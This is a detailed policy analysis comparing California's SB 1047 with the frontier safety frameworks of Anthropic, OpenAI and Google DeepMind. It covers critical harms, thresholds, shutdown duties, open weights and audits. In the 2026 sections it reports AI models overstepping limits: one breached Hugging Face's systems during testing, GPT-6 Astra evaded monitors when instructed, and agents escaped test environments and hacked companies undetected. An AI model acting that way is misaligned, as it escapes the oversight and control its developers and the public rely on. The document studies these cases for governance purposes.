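Publication was the duty that the three companies had most clearly fulfilled already. The bill originally required developers to file their protocols with the proposed Frontier Model Division. In its July letter, Anthropic asked the legislature to require a public version instead, "redacted as appropriate". The August amendments required developers to publish a redacted copy and send it to the Attorney General.

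The bill allowed redactions only where reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or information confidential under state or federal law. The developer initially decided what to remove. The Attorney General could request the full text to check whether the redactions were justified, but the public could not obtain it through a records request because the bill exempted it from the California Public Records Act.

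The voluntary frameworks needed no redactions, since the companies left out whatever they did not want to publish. Anthropic, for instance, had not yet published its first detailed work on evaluating biological risks. Where its testing procedure relied on this work, the full protocol would have had to describe it. Anthropic might have removed the details from the public version on safety grounds, but the Attorney General and the auditor could have read them.

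Anthropic now uses a similar arrangement voluntarily. It publishes Risk Reports on its models with some information redacted, such as details about its training methods.

### False statements about the protocol

Publishing a protocol does not show that a company follows it. In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) wrote that the public and lawmakers had no way to verify whether companies followed their safety plans or what their tests had found. It added that nothing prevented companies from making misleading statements about either, and called the bill's requirement to be honest "a major improvement".

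The relevant clause is weaker than that description suggests. It appears in section 22607, among the whistleblower protections, and prohibits "false or materially misleading statements" about the protocol only when they violate other state law, such as the part of the business code that includes California's unfair competition law. Anthropic was therefore wrong that nothing prevented misleading statements about safety plans if existing law already covered them, and if it did not, the clause did not fill the gap.

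The clause might still have made existing law easier to enforce. The Attorney General could have sued under the bill, and an employee harmed by a violation could have asked a court for an injunction. Developers would also have had to give staff and contractors an anonymous internal channel for reporting misleading statements about the protocol, and send monthly updates to anyone who used it.

Other parts of the bill would probably have done more for honesty. SB 1047 required developers to publish a specific plan and an executive to sign an annual statement about compliance, which would have given outsiders more to disprove than if a company published little about its safety practices. Item B also mattered, because it is much easier to prove that a company lied about testing if it promised to test every three months rather than "as often as needed".

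### What the bill left to the developer

Section 22603(a) left developers to choose their own tests, capability thresholds and safeguards. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* emphasises, for example, that developers could decide how to achieve adequate cybersecurity. One company could have tested its models at every fourfold increase in effective compute and another at every sixfold. Developers had to consider guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology and other bodies, but did not have to adopt it.

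Companies could choose their methods, but item A held the planned protections to the standard of reasonable care. Anthropic's description of the protocol's details as "up to them", meaning the companies, was therefore true only of the methods. Developers might still have had to do more than follow the protocol, because a separate paragraph required them to take reasonable care to implement "other appropriate measures" against unreasonable risks of critical harm, whether or not the protocol mentioned them. In their annual statement to the Attorney General, developers also had to assess the risk that the protocol would fail to prevent such harm even if they complied with it.

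## Critical harms in the bill and capability thresholds in the frameworks

SB 1047's safety protocol, safeguards and limits on release all served to prevent critical harms. The California Legislature listed four kinds in the enrolled text. Each counted only if a covered model or covered model derivative caused it or "materially enabled" it:

- mass casualties from the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
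- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model conducts the attacks or provides precise instructions for them;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from a model's own conduct, where the model acts with limited human oversight, intervention or supervision, and its conduct results in death, great bodily injury, or damage to or loss of property and would be a crime if a human did it;
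- other grave harms to public safety and security, if they are comparably severe.

The final clause on a model's own conduct covered crimes in California's Penal Code that require intent, recklessness or gross negligence, as well as soliciting or aiding such crimes. It would have included a model that defrauded people of $500 million with little supervision. The June version, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarised it, covered only serious or violent felonies, which would have left out most fraud. The cyberattack clause became narrower over the same period. In June it had no condition about the model's role, but the final text added one, which a model that gave a hacker only general advice would not have met.

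The bill did not define "mass casualties", and the weapons clause did not offer a dollar amount of damage as an alternative to them. A radiological device that killed few people but made a business district unusable could therefore count as a critical harm only under the catch-all at the end of the list. "Critical infrastructure" meant systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, public health or safety in California.

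The bill then excluded three kinds of harm:

- harm from information that a covered model or derivative outputs, if an ordinary person could reasonably get the information from other publicly accessible sources;
- harm from a covered model working together with other software, such as another model, unless the covered model materially contributed to that software's ability to do the harm or materially enable it;
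- harm that the developer did not cause or materially enable by creating, storing, using or releasing a covered model or derivative.

The software exclusion would protect a developer whose model played an incidental part in a harm, for instance by translating the menus of someone else's hacking tool. The exclusion based on the developer's own actions probably added little, because creating the model was one of those actions, and almost any harm that a model materially enabled would also have been enabled by its creation.

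### Outcomes and abilities

The bill defined critical harms by their consequences, which nobody can observe before a model is released. A safety framework instead specifies abilities that a developer can test for in advance. For example, in 2023 OpenAI outlined a test that would compare trained biologists using a search engine with others who also had GPT, to see whether access to the model increased success at a task related to biological weapons.

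To infer the risk of a critical harm from such a result, a developer also has to estimate how many people would attempt an attack, whether they could get past the model's safeguards, what else they would need, and how much damage they would do. The companies did much of this reasoning when they chose their thresholds, which simplifies later decisions. But a developer can follow its framework perfectly and still miss a danger for which it never set a threshold.

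The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explicitly limits its thresholds to risks that meet five criteria, one of which is that OpenAI can measure the relevant capability. OpenAI studies some other dangers as "research categories" until it understands them better. The bill did not require that a risk be measurable, so a developer would have had to take reasonable care over a risk even if no good test for it existed.

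The two approaches overlap in places. Meta had no framework in August 2024, but according to METR, it later based its thresholds on whether a model would uniquely enable scenarios that could lead to catastrophic outcomes. Even after the legislature dropped the term "hazardous capability", the bill required developers to assess a model's abilities before release by determining whether it was "reasonably capable" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm.

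### Where the companies drew their lines

In 2023, level 3 of Anthropic's policy covered catastrophic misuse and early signs of self-replication. The company guessed that a level 4 model might be the main source of national security risk in a field such as biological weapons, or might cause millions of deaths if deployed without safeguards.

The gap between the bill and OpenAI's framework was clearer in the grades OpenAI used in August 2024. A model was "medium" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats if it gave existing experts meaningfully better help in creating a known threat. It was "high" if it gave such help to anyone with basic training in a relevant field, or enabled an expert to develop a new kind of threat. OpenAI allowed itself to release medium models because it thought experts already knew so much that the added risk was limited. But a model that helps an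 expert build a known weapon might still materially enable mass casualties, so the bill would have required OpenAI to assess that possibility and take reasonable care to prevent it. METR notes that OpenAI later rated o1-preview and o1-mini medium because they could help experts with operational planning for known biological threats.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Its first framework set them in four fields. Version 3.0 divides them into three groups: misuse, machine learning research, and misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions).

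The other two companies have reorganised their thresholds as well. OpenAI's second version has only "High" and "Critical" thresholds. Anthropic now uses AI Safety Levels only to describe its existing safeguards. Its current policy, version 3.4, has four thresholds:

- helping people with basic technical training to produce known kinds of chemical or biological weapons;
- replacing the rare experts needed to develop new ones;
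- holding a position from which a misaligned system could carry out sabotage that made a later global catastrophe much more likely;
- automating or dramatically accelerating research in fields such as AI itself.

### How much harm counts

The frameworks address much larger disasters than the bill does, at least in economic terms. Anthropic's 2023 policy gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe. OpenAI's beta framework used the same dollar range or the death or severe harm of "many individuals". Even $200 billion, the low end of that range, is 400 times the bill's $500 million threshold.

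A cyberattack that closed California's ports and caused $3 billion of damage but no deaths would exceed the bill's damage threshold sixfold, yet fall far short of either company's definition of a catastrophe. The bill and the companies' definitions may have differed less on deaths, although a court would have had to decide how many casualties counted as "mass casualties".

The gap matters more when a company decides whether its safeguards are good enough than when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. The company may judge its safeguards by their ability to prevent a much larger disaster. For thresholds, however, OpenAI's 2023 cybersecurity grades described what a model could do to well-protected systems and did not require any particular amount of damage, so a model capable of the attack on the ports might well have reached "high".

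The second version of OpenAI's framework counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs into the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI says it set the bar high so that the worst risks would get enough attention, and that its wider safety work covers lesser harms. Anthropic no longer gives a figure. It describes catastrophic risks as the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and does not adopt legal definitions such as the one in SB 53.

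### Persuasion, AI research and the catch-all

The table compares the subjects each company covered in August 2024 with those in the versions discussed above: Anthropic's from July 2026, OpenAI's from April 2025 and Google DeepMind's from September 2025.

| Subject | SB 1047 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Mass casualties | 2024: part of level 3. Later: two thresholds | 2024: yes. Later: yes | 2024: biological only. Later: both |
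| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Mass casualties | 2024: part of level 3. Later: no separate threshold | 2024: yes. Later: research category | 2024: no. Later: yes |
| Cyberattacks | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage, through critical infrastructure | 2024: part of level 3. Later: no separate threshold | 2024: yes. Later: yes | 2024: yes. Later: yes |
| Persuasion | Only through a resulting critical harm | 2024: no. Later: no | 2024: yes. Later: no | 2024: no. Later: yes |
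| Automated AI research | Only through a resulting critical harm | 2024: early ideas for level 4. Later: yes | 2024: yes. Later: yes | 2024: yes. Later: yes |
| Autonomous or misaligned behaviour | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage, through criminal conduct | 2024: self-replication. Later: sabotage | 2024: yes. Later: research categories | 2024: yes. Later: yes |

OpenAI was the only one of the three to cover persuasion in August 2024. It would have graded a model "high" if the model was as persuasive as someone who could change opinion across a country, because such a model could dramatically affect elections. OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* sets risk tiers for harmful manipulation, as well as for cyber offence, weapons and loss of control. OpenAI (2026) presented the framework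 as an explanation of how the company's practices fit new laws in California and the European Union.

The bill covered some harmful persuasion without naming it. The clause on a model's own conduct could apply if a model ran a large fraud with little supervision, but only the catch-all clause might apply if human criminals closely directed the same fraud.

It is unclear how far the catch-all would have extended. Courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things similar to the items before it. A drone attack that humans directed and a covered model materially enabled would be a strong candidate for coverage, since it could cause mass casualties without a listed weapon or a cyberattack. The case for covering election manipulation would be weaker. It could gravely damage a democracy, but the other clauses all involve casualties or destruction, and the catch-all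 itself is limited to harms to public safety and security.

Automated AI research raises a different problem because it harms nobody directly. The companies set thresholds for it partly because rapid progress could outrun their ability to test and control new models. The second version of OpenAI's framework, for instance, sets one Critical threshold at completing a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. Under the bill, a developer would have considered such an ability only as a route to critical harm. If a covered model helped build a second model that caused a disaster, the first model might have "materially enabled" the disaster. The software exclusion would not apply if the first model had materially contributed to the second one's dangerous abilities.

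### Information that people can get elsewhere

Both the bill and the frameworks made allowances for what people could already learn without the model. The bill's exclusion covered only information that a non-specialist could reasonably obtain elsewhere. It would not apply if a model carried out a hacking attack itself, even if anyone could find instructions for the attack online.

It is less clear how the exclusion would apply if a model assembled scattered public facts into a workable plan. A developer could argue that the model had disclosed nothing new because each fact was already public, and the Attorney General could answer that the plan was itself information the public could not otherwise get. The frameworks largely avoid this dispute by measuring how much the model increases what people can achieve. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, testers could run controlled experiments comparing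 people with access to a model to similar people without it.

The comparison also depends on which other sources the baseline includes. Anthropic's 2023 baseline left out other companies' language models, but the company planned to let a model return to level 2 if defences improved or dangerous information became more widely available from other sources. OpenAI now compares its models with the tools available in 2021, so later AI models can't make the same ability seem less dangerous. For new chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's current baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

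The bill's baseline would have moved over time, because information from models too small for the bill to cover could count as publicly accessible. As those models improved, the exclusion could have grown to include information that only the largest models had once provided.

Anthropic's policy now lets the company take competitors' models into account in a way the bill did not. If Anthropic judges that the industry as a whole is creating a high level of risk, it may justify going ahead partly on the grounds that its own models add relatively little to that risk. It must explain this reasoning in a Risk Report, which its board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve if the argument is a major part of the justification. Under the bill, a developer could have made a similar argument about whether its risk was unreasonable, but could not have used the public-information exclusion to discount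 information that rival covered models also provided.

### What followed from a dangerous result

Section 22603(b) of the bill set out a developer's duties of assessment, record-keeping, safeguards and traceability before it released a covered model or used it for anything beyond training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance. The developer had to keep its test records for as long as the model was available and for five years afterwards. For safeguards and traceability, it had to take reasonable care but did not have to guarantee success.

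If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, section 22603(c) prohibited the release or use. The Assembly committee expected this to happen "only in extreme cases". A developer made its own assessment and did not need the state's permission to go ahead. It then had 30 days after the first release or use to send the Attorney General a statement that included the assessment's outcome.

Under the bill, a developer could therefore release a model with a dangerous capability if safeguards reduced the risk to a reasonable level. OpenAI's beta framework similarly allowed the release of a model graded high before mitigation if safeguards lowered the grade to medium, and OpenAI suggested that restricting access to trusted customers might be enough. Anthropic described its level 3 safeguards in more detail. They included automated misuse detection, keeping inputs and outputs for at least 30 days,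 and testing in which world-class experts had to fail to get significant help causing a catastrophe.

The bill was stricter than OpenAI's beta framework about a company's use of its own models. Before letting its staff write software with a new covered model, a developer would have had to complete the same assessment as for a public release. OpenAI's release limit applied to deployment, which the company defined as releasing technology for external impact. Anthropic's level 3 deployment measures did cover internal use.

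The frameworks restricted training more than the bill did. The bill's prohibition did not stop a developer from continuing to train a dangerous model, whereas Anthropic promised to pause training if its security fell behind, and OpenAI limited further development of models graded critical. Anthropic now promises to delay development or deployment only in certain circumstances that depend on its competitors, although it says it would strongly consider a pause in others.

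### GPT-6 Astra under both tests

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in 2026 shows how the two approaches could lead to different decisions. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. During testing, another unreleased OpenAI model had recently breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

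OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) followed on 18 August. OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) remained on hold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

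By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can exploit known software flaws, and further evidence from expert assessments. OpenAI nevertheless judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release", and it released the model two days later. Its *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as its first model with a Critical rating for cybersecurity.

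OpenAI's second framework required the company to halt further development at the Critical threshold until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI slowed development but did not stop it. Some Astra training continued under stricter controls in August, and the large training run resumed on 28 August, before OpenAI announced the Critical rating on 1 September. Whether this complied with the framework depends on when the obligation began. If it began with the announcement, OpenAI could argue that its new safeguards already met the standard. If it began when OpenAI first suspected that Astra had crossed the threshold, the company would have to show that it had specified the standard before the August training continued.

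To release Astra under the beta framework, OpenAI would have had to show that the model was no more than "medium" for cybersecurity with its safeguards on, instead of making a general judgement that it had sufficiently minimised the risk. But Astra might not have been "critical" under the corresponding part of the beta definition, which required a model to find and exploit flaws across all software projects. The current version requires it to do so in many well-protected critical systems.

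If SB 1047 had been in force and Astra had met the bill's thresholds for computing power and cost, the model's Critical rating would almost have settled whether it was reasonably capable of materially enabling a critical harm. OpenAI warns in its own framework that abilities at that level could lead to attacks on military or industrial systems. The bill's exclusion for public information would have been little help to OpenAI, because Astra could find previously unknown flaws.

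OpenAI would then have had to show that it had taken reasonable care over safeguards and that the remaining risk was not unreasonable. Its published results include evidence for and against this. In tests that tried to get around its restrictions on cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also limited access to Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities and added monitoring that could stop unauthorised actions. Real attackers would have to get past these safeguards too, so the 8.5 percent of requests that Astra did not refuse is not an estimate of how often they would succeed. However, Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers instructed it to.

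OpenAI's decision that Astra was safe enough to release would not have shown that the model met the bill's standard, mainly because the bill also covered smaller harms. The company had judged the risk of severe harm, which its framework defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Under the bill, it would also have had to consider an attack on critical infrastructure that caused $500 million in damage. Safeguards that make the larger disaster very unlikely could still leave a significant risk of the smaller one. OpenAI might well have met the bill's standard too, but it would have needed a separate analysis, and the Attorney General could have challenged the result in court.

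The bill would have done less about the Hugging Face breach. The model involved was being evaluated, and sections 22603(b) and (c) did not apply to use exclusively for "reasonable evaluation". The Attorney General could have argued that a test was not reasonable if it allowed a model to break into another company's systems. Otherwise, the state would have had to rely on the bill's other duties, such as taking security measures before training and reporting safety incidents within 72 hours.

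## The shutdown requirement

Under SB 1047, as the California Legislature passed it, a developer needed the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before it began training a covered model, and this requirement applied even while the developer was only testing the model. The shutdown had to cover every copy and derivative under the developer's control, including those serving customers and those its own researchers used. The developer did not have to delete any weights, so it could restart the model later.

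Turning off a model in a data centre is not technically hard, but finding every copy could be harder, since a large developer might have copies in research projects, consumer products and business partners' data centres. The bill did not define "control", so lawyers could have disagreed about whether the developer controlled a copy that a cloud company ran on its own machines under contract.

### Who decided when to shut a model down

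The bill left developers to choose the conditions for a shutdown, which they had to describe in detail in item H of the safety and security protocol. A developer might have chosen, for example, evidence that a model was copying itself to outside computers, or misuse that its filters could not stop. If one of these conditions occurred, the developer had to carry out the shutdown, because the bill required it to implement the protocol as written. A developer could have tried to avoid this by writing very narrow conditions, but its overall precautions still had to amount to reasonable care.

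When shutting a model down, the developer had to consider, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. If hospitals or electricity companies had come to depend on a model, switching it off without warning could endanger people. The clause did not exempt such uses or set a time limit for ending them. Under a sensible protocol, the developer would probably have stopped training and most public access at once and given hospitals a few hours to move to another system, though a court might have had to decide whether a shutdown with that delay was still prompt.

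The state could not have ordered a shutdown itself. The Attorney General would have had to sue over a violation and ask a court for an injunction. As of June 2024, the bill listed a court-ordered full shutdown and deletion of the model and its weights as remedies, but only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final text named neither remedy but allowed injunctions for any violation, so a court could probably still have ordered a shutdown if, for instance, a developer had ignored the conditions in its own protocol.

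The bill exempted a product or service from the developer's duties to the extent that those duties would "strictly conflict" with the terms of a contract with a federal body. A developer that had promised a federal agency uninterrupted service might therefore have been free to keep that agency's copy of the model running while it shut down the rest.

### The duty on operators of computing clusters

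The bill placed a similar duty on companies that rent out computing power. It defined a computing cluster as a set of machines on a very fast network that could train AI and perform at least 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, the smallest such cluster would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations, the bill's size threshold for covered models.

If a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to be able to promptly shut down any resources that customer was using to train or operate models, including smaller ones. The June version had applied this duty only to resources used to train a covered model.

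An operator could therefore have cut off a developer that would not or could not stop its own model. But the bill only required operators to have this capability and did not specify when to use it. They also did not have to write down conditions for a shutdown or consider critical infrastructure, although a cloud company that switched off a large customer could cause as much disruption as the developer could.

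The penalties for operators were smaller but easier to impose. Even if nobody had been harmed, a court could fine an operator up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for a later one, with a limit of $10 million for related violations. A developer without a working shutdown capability could face a penalty based on its training costs, but only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat.

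### Pauses in the developers' frameworks

In August 2024, the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind mainly provided for pausing development or holding back a release. A company could do both while its existing models kept running.

Anthropic planned for the possibility that a released model would turn out to be more capable than its tests had shown. It would stop offering the model to new customers, check existing uses for serious risks and add safeguards where necessary. It expected full withdrawals to be rare, because its tests were supposed to give warning well before a model became dangerous. OpenAI also planned for emergencies, with safety drills at least once a year.

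None of the three frameworks committed its developer to having the technical ability to stop all training and every running copy at once. The companies may well have had that ability anyway, at least for models on their own servers. SB 1047 would have required them to establish it before training, re-evaluate it every year and let an auditor check it.

The current frameworks of Anthropic and OpenAI also provide for conditional pauses. Even OpenAI's two-week pause in August 2026 stopped only some of its training, far short of a full shutdown.

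It can also be hard to tell whether a company has kept a promise to pause. Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) and found the commitments too vague to predict what a company would do or to determine whether it had done what it promised. A shutdown capability is easier to check, because an auditor can ask for a list of running copies and watch the developer turn some of them off.

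### The dispute over open-weight models

Developers of open-weight models worried about the shutdown requirement from early on. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that developers would have to build shutdown capabilities "into their models" and might be liable for uses they could not control, which would make it harder for them to publish weights. It argued that liability should rest with the user who intended harm.

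The wording of the bill gave some grounds for this concern. The legislature changed the definition of a full shutdown twice between early June and the final vote:

| Version | What had to stop | Which copies counted |
|---|---|---|
| Early June 2024 | The model, with all copies and derivatives | Those on computers and storage devices held by the original developer or by an operator of a computing cluster, except under certain licences |
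| Committee amendments, 18 June | "Any" of three things: training, a covered model, its derivatives | Derivatives controlled by the developer |
| Final text, August | "All" of the same three things | The model and derivatives, if controlled by the developer |

Read literally, the early June definition included a copy of the model that a stranger had downloaded and was running on a large cloud service, because the cloud company operated a computing cluster. The original developer could not have shut that copy down.

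The exception for certain licences was apparently meant to solve this problem. It applied where the licensor had not granted the licence "on a discretionary basis" and the parties had not negotiated it separately. That roughly describes an open licence, which anyone can accept on the same terms. The Chamber found the exception "unnecessarily difficult to interpret" and thought it did not go far enough.

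The Assembly committee responded by excluding derivatives outside the developer's control. It explained that developers could now build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trained or ran a model, rather than the model itself. It wrote that open-source users could "rest easy" because the models they downloaded would not contain "an immutable kill switch".

The June amendments were loosely worded. Because the definition used "any," a developer could have argued that it only needed to be able to stop training, and "a covered model" was still not limited to models the developer controlled. The final text fixed both problems.

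The amendments met the Chamber's objection to the shutdown requirement but not its objection to liability. A developer that published its weights no longer had to be able to shut down other people's copies, but it still had to take reasonable care that those copies would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This duty was probably the more serious obstacle to publishing a powerful model, because the developer could not fix a dangerous mistake after release.

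### After the weights are out

A full shutdown would have had little effect on a model whose weights were already public. The developer could have stopped its own copies and any further training, but downloaded copies would have kept running, and their users could have removed the safeguards.

The duty on cluster operators would have helped only with the largest users. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, which were widely used for AI in 2024, would need about 400 years to perform 10^26 operations, so a customer renting one would not have had enough computing power to train a covered model. But the same server could run some of the largest open-weight models of the time.

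A shutdown also could not have affected a copy of the weights that a thief had already taken, though it might have interrupted a theft in progress, particularly if the model itself was sending its weights to outside computers. The developer would have had to report the theft or escape of weights as a safety incident, which might have helped the authorities find the copy.

The shutdown duty was therefore most useful for models that developers kept on their own servers, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did with their most capable models. For an open-weight model, the bill relied on the developer's assessment before release, which would have had to account for publication being irreversible.

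### The return of the idea in 2026

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a group of experts to advise on AI regulation. Their June 2025 report supported the bill's whistleblower protections but did not mention a kill switch, as TechRepublic noted in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say*.

Newsom returned to the idea on 18 September 2026. His *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cited recent cases in which AI agents had defeated their developers' security measures and hacked other companies, sometimes going undetected for months. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) said the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier.

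The order gave the state's Government Operations Agency until 16 November to advise whether amending state law to require a kill switch for frontier models would be technically feasible and effective. The order itself did not require anyone to build one. Under the proposal, an independent verification organisation (an outside body that assesses AI systems for safety) would continually check that the switch worked. The agency had to consult the Governor's Office of Emergency Services and national experts.

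Newsom released the agency's report on 18 November, and his office summarised it in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The agency recommended independent testing, baseline safety standards set by the state, and verified "risk-containment protocols" that companies would develop for shutting down their models. It also recommended that the state have the authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

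The first of these recommendations is close to SB 1047, which also required a developer to have a shutdown capability and a written plan for using it. The second would give the state a power that the bill did not. According to *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026), officials would use this power when a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong.

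The difference would matter most in an emergency that a developer had not foreseen. Suppose a protocol under SB 1047 required a shutdown only if a model copied itself to outside computers, and the model instead began to interfere with a water company's control systems. Leaving the model on would not have violated that requirement. The Attorney General would have had to persuade a court that the developer had violated another duty, such as reasonable care. Under the 2026 recommendation, the emergency itself could justify a state order.

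The recommendation is not yet law, and Newsom has presented the report as a blueprint for legislation. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the legislature to put "real shutdown authority" into law, according to the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), a collection of supportive reactions. The legislature would have to decide which officials could issue a shutdown order, what evidence they would need and how a company could challenge the order.

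### Objections to the new proposal

Kay (2026) reported in *Newsom signed an executive order to look into possible AI regulations* the objection that a kill switch "might not be technically feasible". A state order could make a company turn off the copies in its own data centres, so the objection is not convincing for those. It is much stronger for a model that has already spread to other computers, because the order could not recall those copies. This limitation is serious because Kay's report followed dozens of incidents in which models escaped their testing environments.

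Some specialists also doubted that a legal requirement would be useful. Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI expected the report's kill-switch section to be "kind of silly / not useful", but he changed his mind after reading it and praised its advice on how emergency shutdown powers should work.

Andrew Freedman, another supporter of the report, expects disagreements about state and federal powers, logistics, timing and costs. The dispute over state power could be particularly sharp for emergency shutdowns, because a California order to a company such as OpenAI could cut off users across the country.

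Officials could also order an unnecessary shutdown, because they would often have to act quickly and rely on information from the company they were overruling. Such a shutdown could interrupt hospitals and other essential services. SB 1047 required developers to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when they shut down a model, and a law that let the state order shutdowns would need a similar rule for officials.

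## Third-party audits

Under SB 1047, developers would have assessed their own models, and audits would have been the main routine outside check on those assessments. The legislature wrote two versions of the audit rule in the summer of 2024, and the first gave auditors much more power over a model's release.

### From a certificate to a yearly report

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added mandatory audits in its June amendments. From 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate of compliance from an outside auditor accredited by the proposed Frontier Model Division before using a covered model or making it available to others.

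The certificate came fairly close to a "state-sponsored licensing regime", although the committee said that the bill did not create one. A developer could not have released a model without approval from a private auditor authorised by the state, though no official would have approved individual models. If the auditor refused or took six months, the developer would have had to wait or find another.

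The certificate did not survive the August amendments. The California Legislature instead required an annual audit with a published report.

| | June 2024 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| First audits | 2028 | 2026 |
| When | Before use or release | Every year |
| What the auditor produced | A certificate of compliance | A signed report, which the developer published with redactions |
| Who could do the audit | Auditors with state accreditation | Any independent auditor who followed best practices and state regulations |
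| Release without the auditor's approval | Prohibited | Allowed, unless an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained |

The change meant that an auditor could no longer hold up a release, but it also brought the first audits forward by two years and let the public read the results. The annual audit applied earlier in a model's life too, because it covered every developer of a covered model, even before the model's release.

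### What the auditor had to examine

The bill required the auditor to check compliance with all of section 22603, which contained almost all of a developer's safety duties, from security before training to incident reports after release. It did not require the auditor to test the model, though an auditor might have read the test records to see whether the developer had run the tests in its protocol.

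The auditor's report had to include:

- a detailed assessment of what the developer had done to comply;
- any violations the auditor had found, with recommendations for improving compliance;
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it had given the senior staff responsible for compliance enough power to do the job;
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

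The developer had to give the auditor any unredacted materials the audit required. The developer could redact the published report on the same terms as the protocol. It did not have to adopt the auditor's recommendations, but ignoring a reported violation would have been risky because the report would have given the Attorney General useful evidence for a lawsuit.

The developer would also have chosen its own auditor and presumably paid for the audit. An auditor who hopes to be rehired has a reason to be lenient, a familiar problem in financial auditing. SB 1047 addressed this partly through penalties. An auditor who broke the audit rules intentionally or recklessly, rather than by honest mistake, would have faced the same fines as the operator of a computing cluster, up to $10 million in total for related violations.

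The penalty clause appears to contain a drafting error. It singles out violations of paragraph 6, which requires the developer to publish the report, but the ban on knowing misrepresentations by auditors is in paragraph 7. The error would probably have done little harm, because the rest of the clause covered intentional violations, which include knowing misrepresentations.

### Who set the rules for audits

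SB 1047 would have required the Government Operations Agency to issue binding regulations by 1 January 2027 to protect the integrity and independence of audits. The first audits were due in 2026, so unless the agency finished early, auditors would have had only "best practices for auditors" to guide them in the first year. Few such practices existed, because nobody had yet audited a company against a law like this one.

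The agency's regulations needed the approval of a new Board of Frontier Models. In the June version, the board had five members and supervised the Frontier Model Division. In the final text it had nine:

- five whom the governor would appoint and the Senate confirm: a member of the open-source community, a member of the AI industry, and experts in AI safety, in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
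- two academics with expertise in AI, whom the Speaker of the Assembly would appoint;
- two whom the Senate Rules Committee would appoint.

No board member could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated. The industry's representative therefore could not have worked for or owned shares in a company such as OpenAI, and would probably have come from a firm too small for the bill to cover.

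The board would also have had to approve the agency's annual guidance on preventing unreasonable risks and its changes to the computing thresholds. Neither body would have audited developers or decided whether they could release a model. The Attorney General would have enforced the bill.

### The officer's signed statement

The bill also required the company's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to sign a statement of compliance to the Attorney General each year. The statement had to assess the critical harms the model might cause and explain how the officer had verified compliance, including which documents the officer had read, what testing supported the statement and how to contact any outsiders the officer had relied on.

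These details would have made it harder for an executive to sign without checking. If the company had skipped its tests, the Attorney General could have compared the officer's list of documents with what those documents showed. The auditor's report would have been a second account of the same year, so any conflict with the officer's statement would have been an obvious place to start an investigation.

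The statement might also have become public, because the bill exempted the full protocol and the full audit report from the California Public Records Act but not the statement. Someone could have requested a copy, although the state might have found another legal ground for withholding parts of it.

### Outsiders in the 2024 frameworks

The frameworks in force in August 2024 mostly involved outsiders in testing models. A tester tries to find out what a model can do or whether its safeguards hold. A compliance auditor checks whether the company did what it promised, so a company can pass either check and fail the other. A compliance audit may include tests, but it also covers matters such as staff access to the weights and whether the right people approved a decision.

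OpenAI's beta framework came closest to an audit. In it, OpenAI promised that qualified, independent third parties would audit its test results and safeguards, either by reproducing the findings or by reviewing the methods. Its Safety Advisory Group would decide how often to hold these audits, and its leadership or board could also request one. The audits would have helped show whether OpenAI was reporting its results accurately. But they had no fixed schedule and did not cover the rest of the framework, such as whether OpenAI held its yearly safety drills.

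Google DeepMind planned only to explore how to involve independent third parties in its risk assessments and safeguards. Under its first policy, Anthropic relied on its own Responsible Scaling Officer to track compliance. None of the three companies had promised a yearly outside audit of whether it was following its framework.

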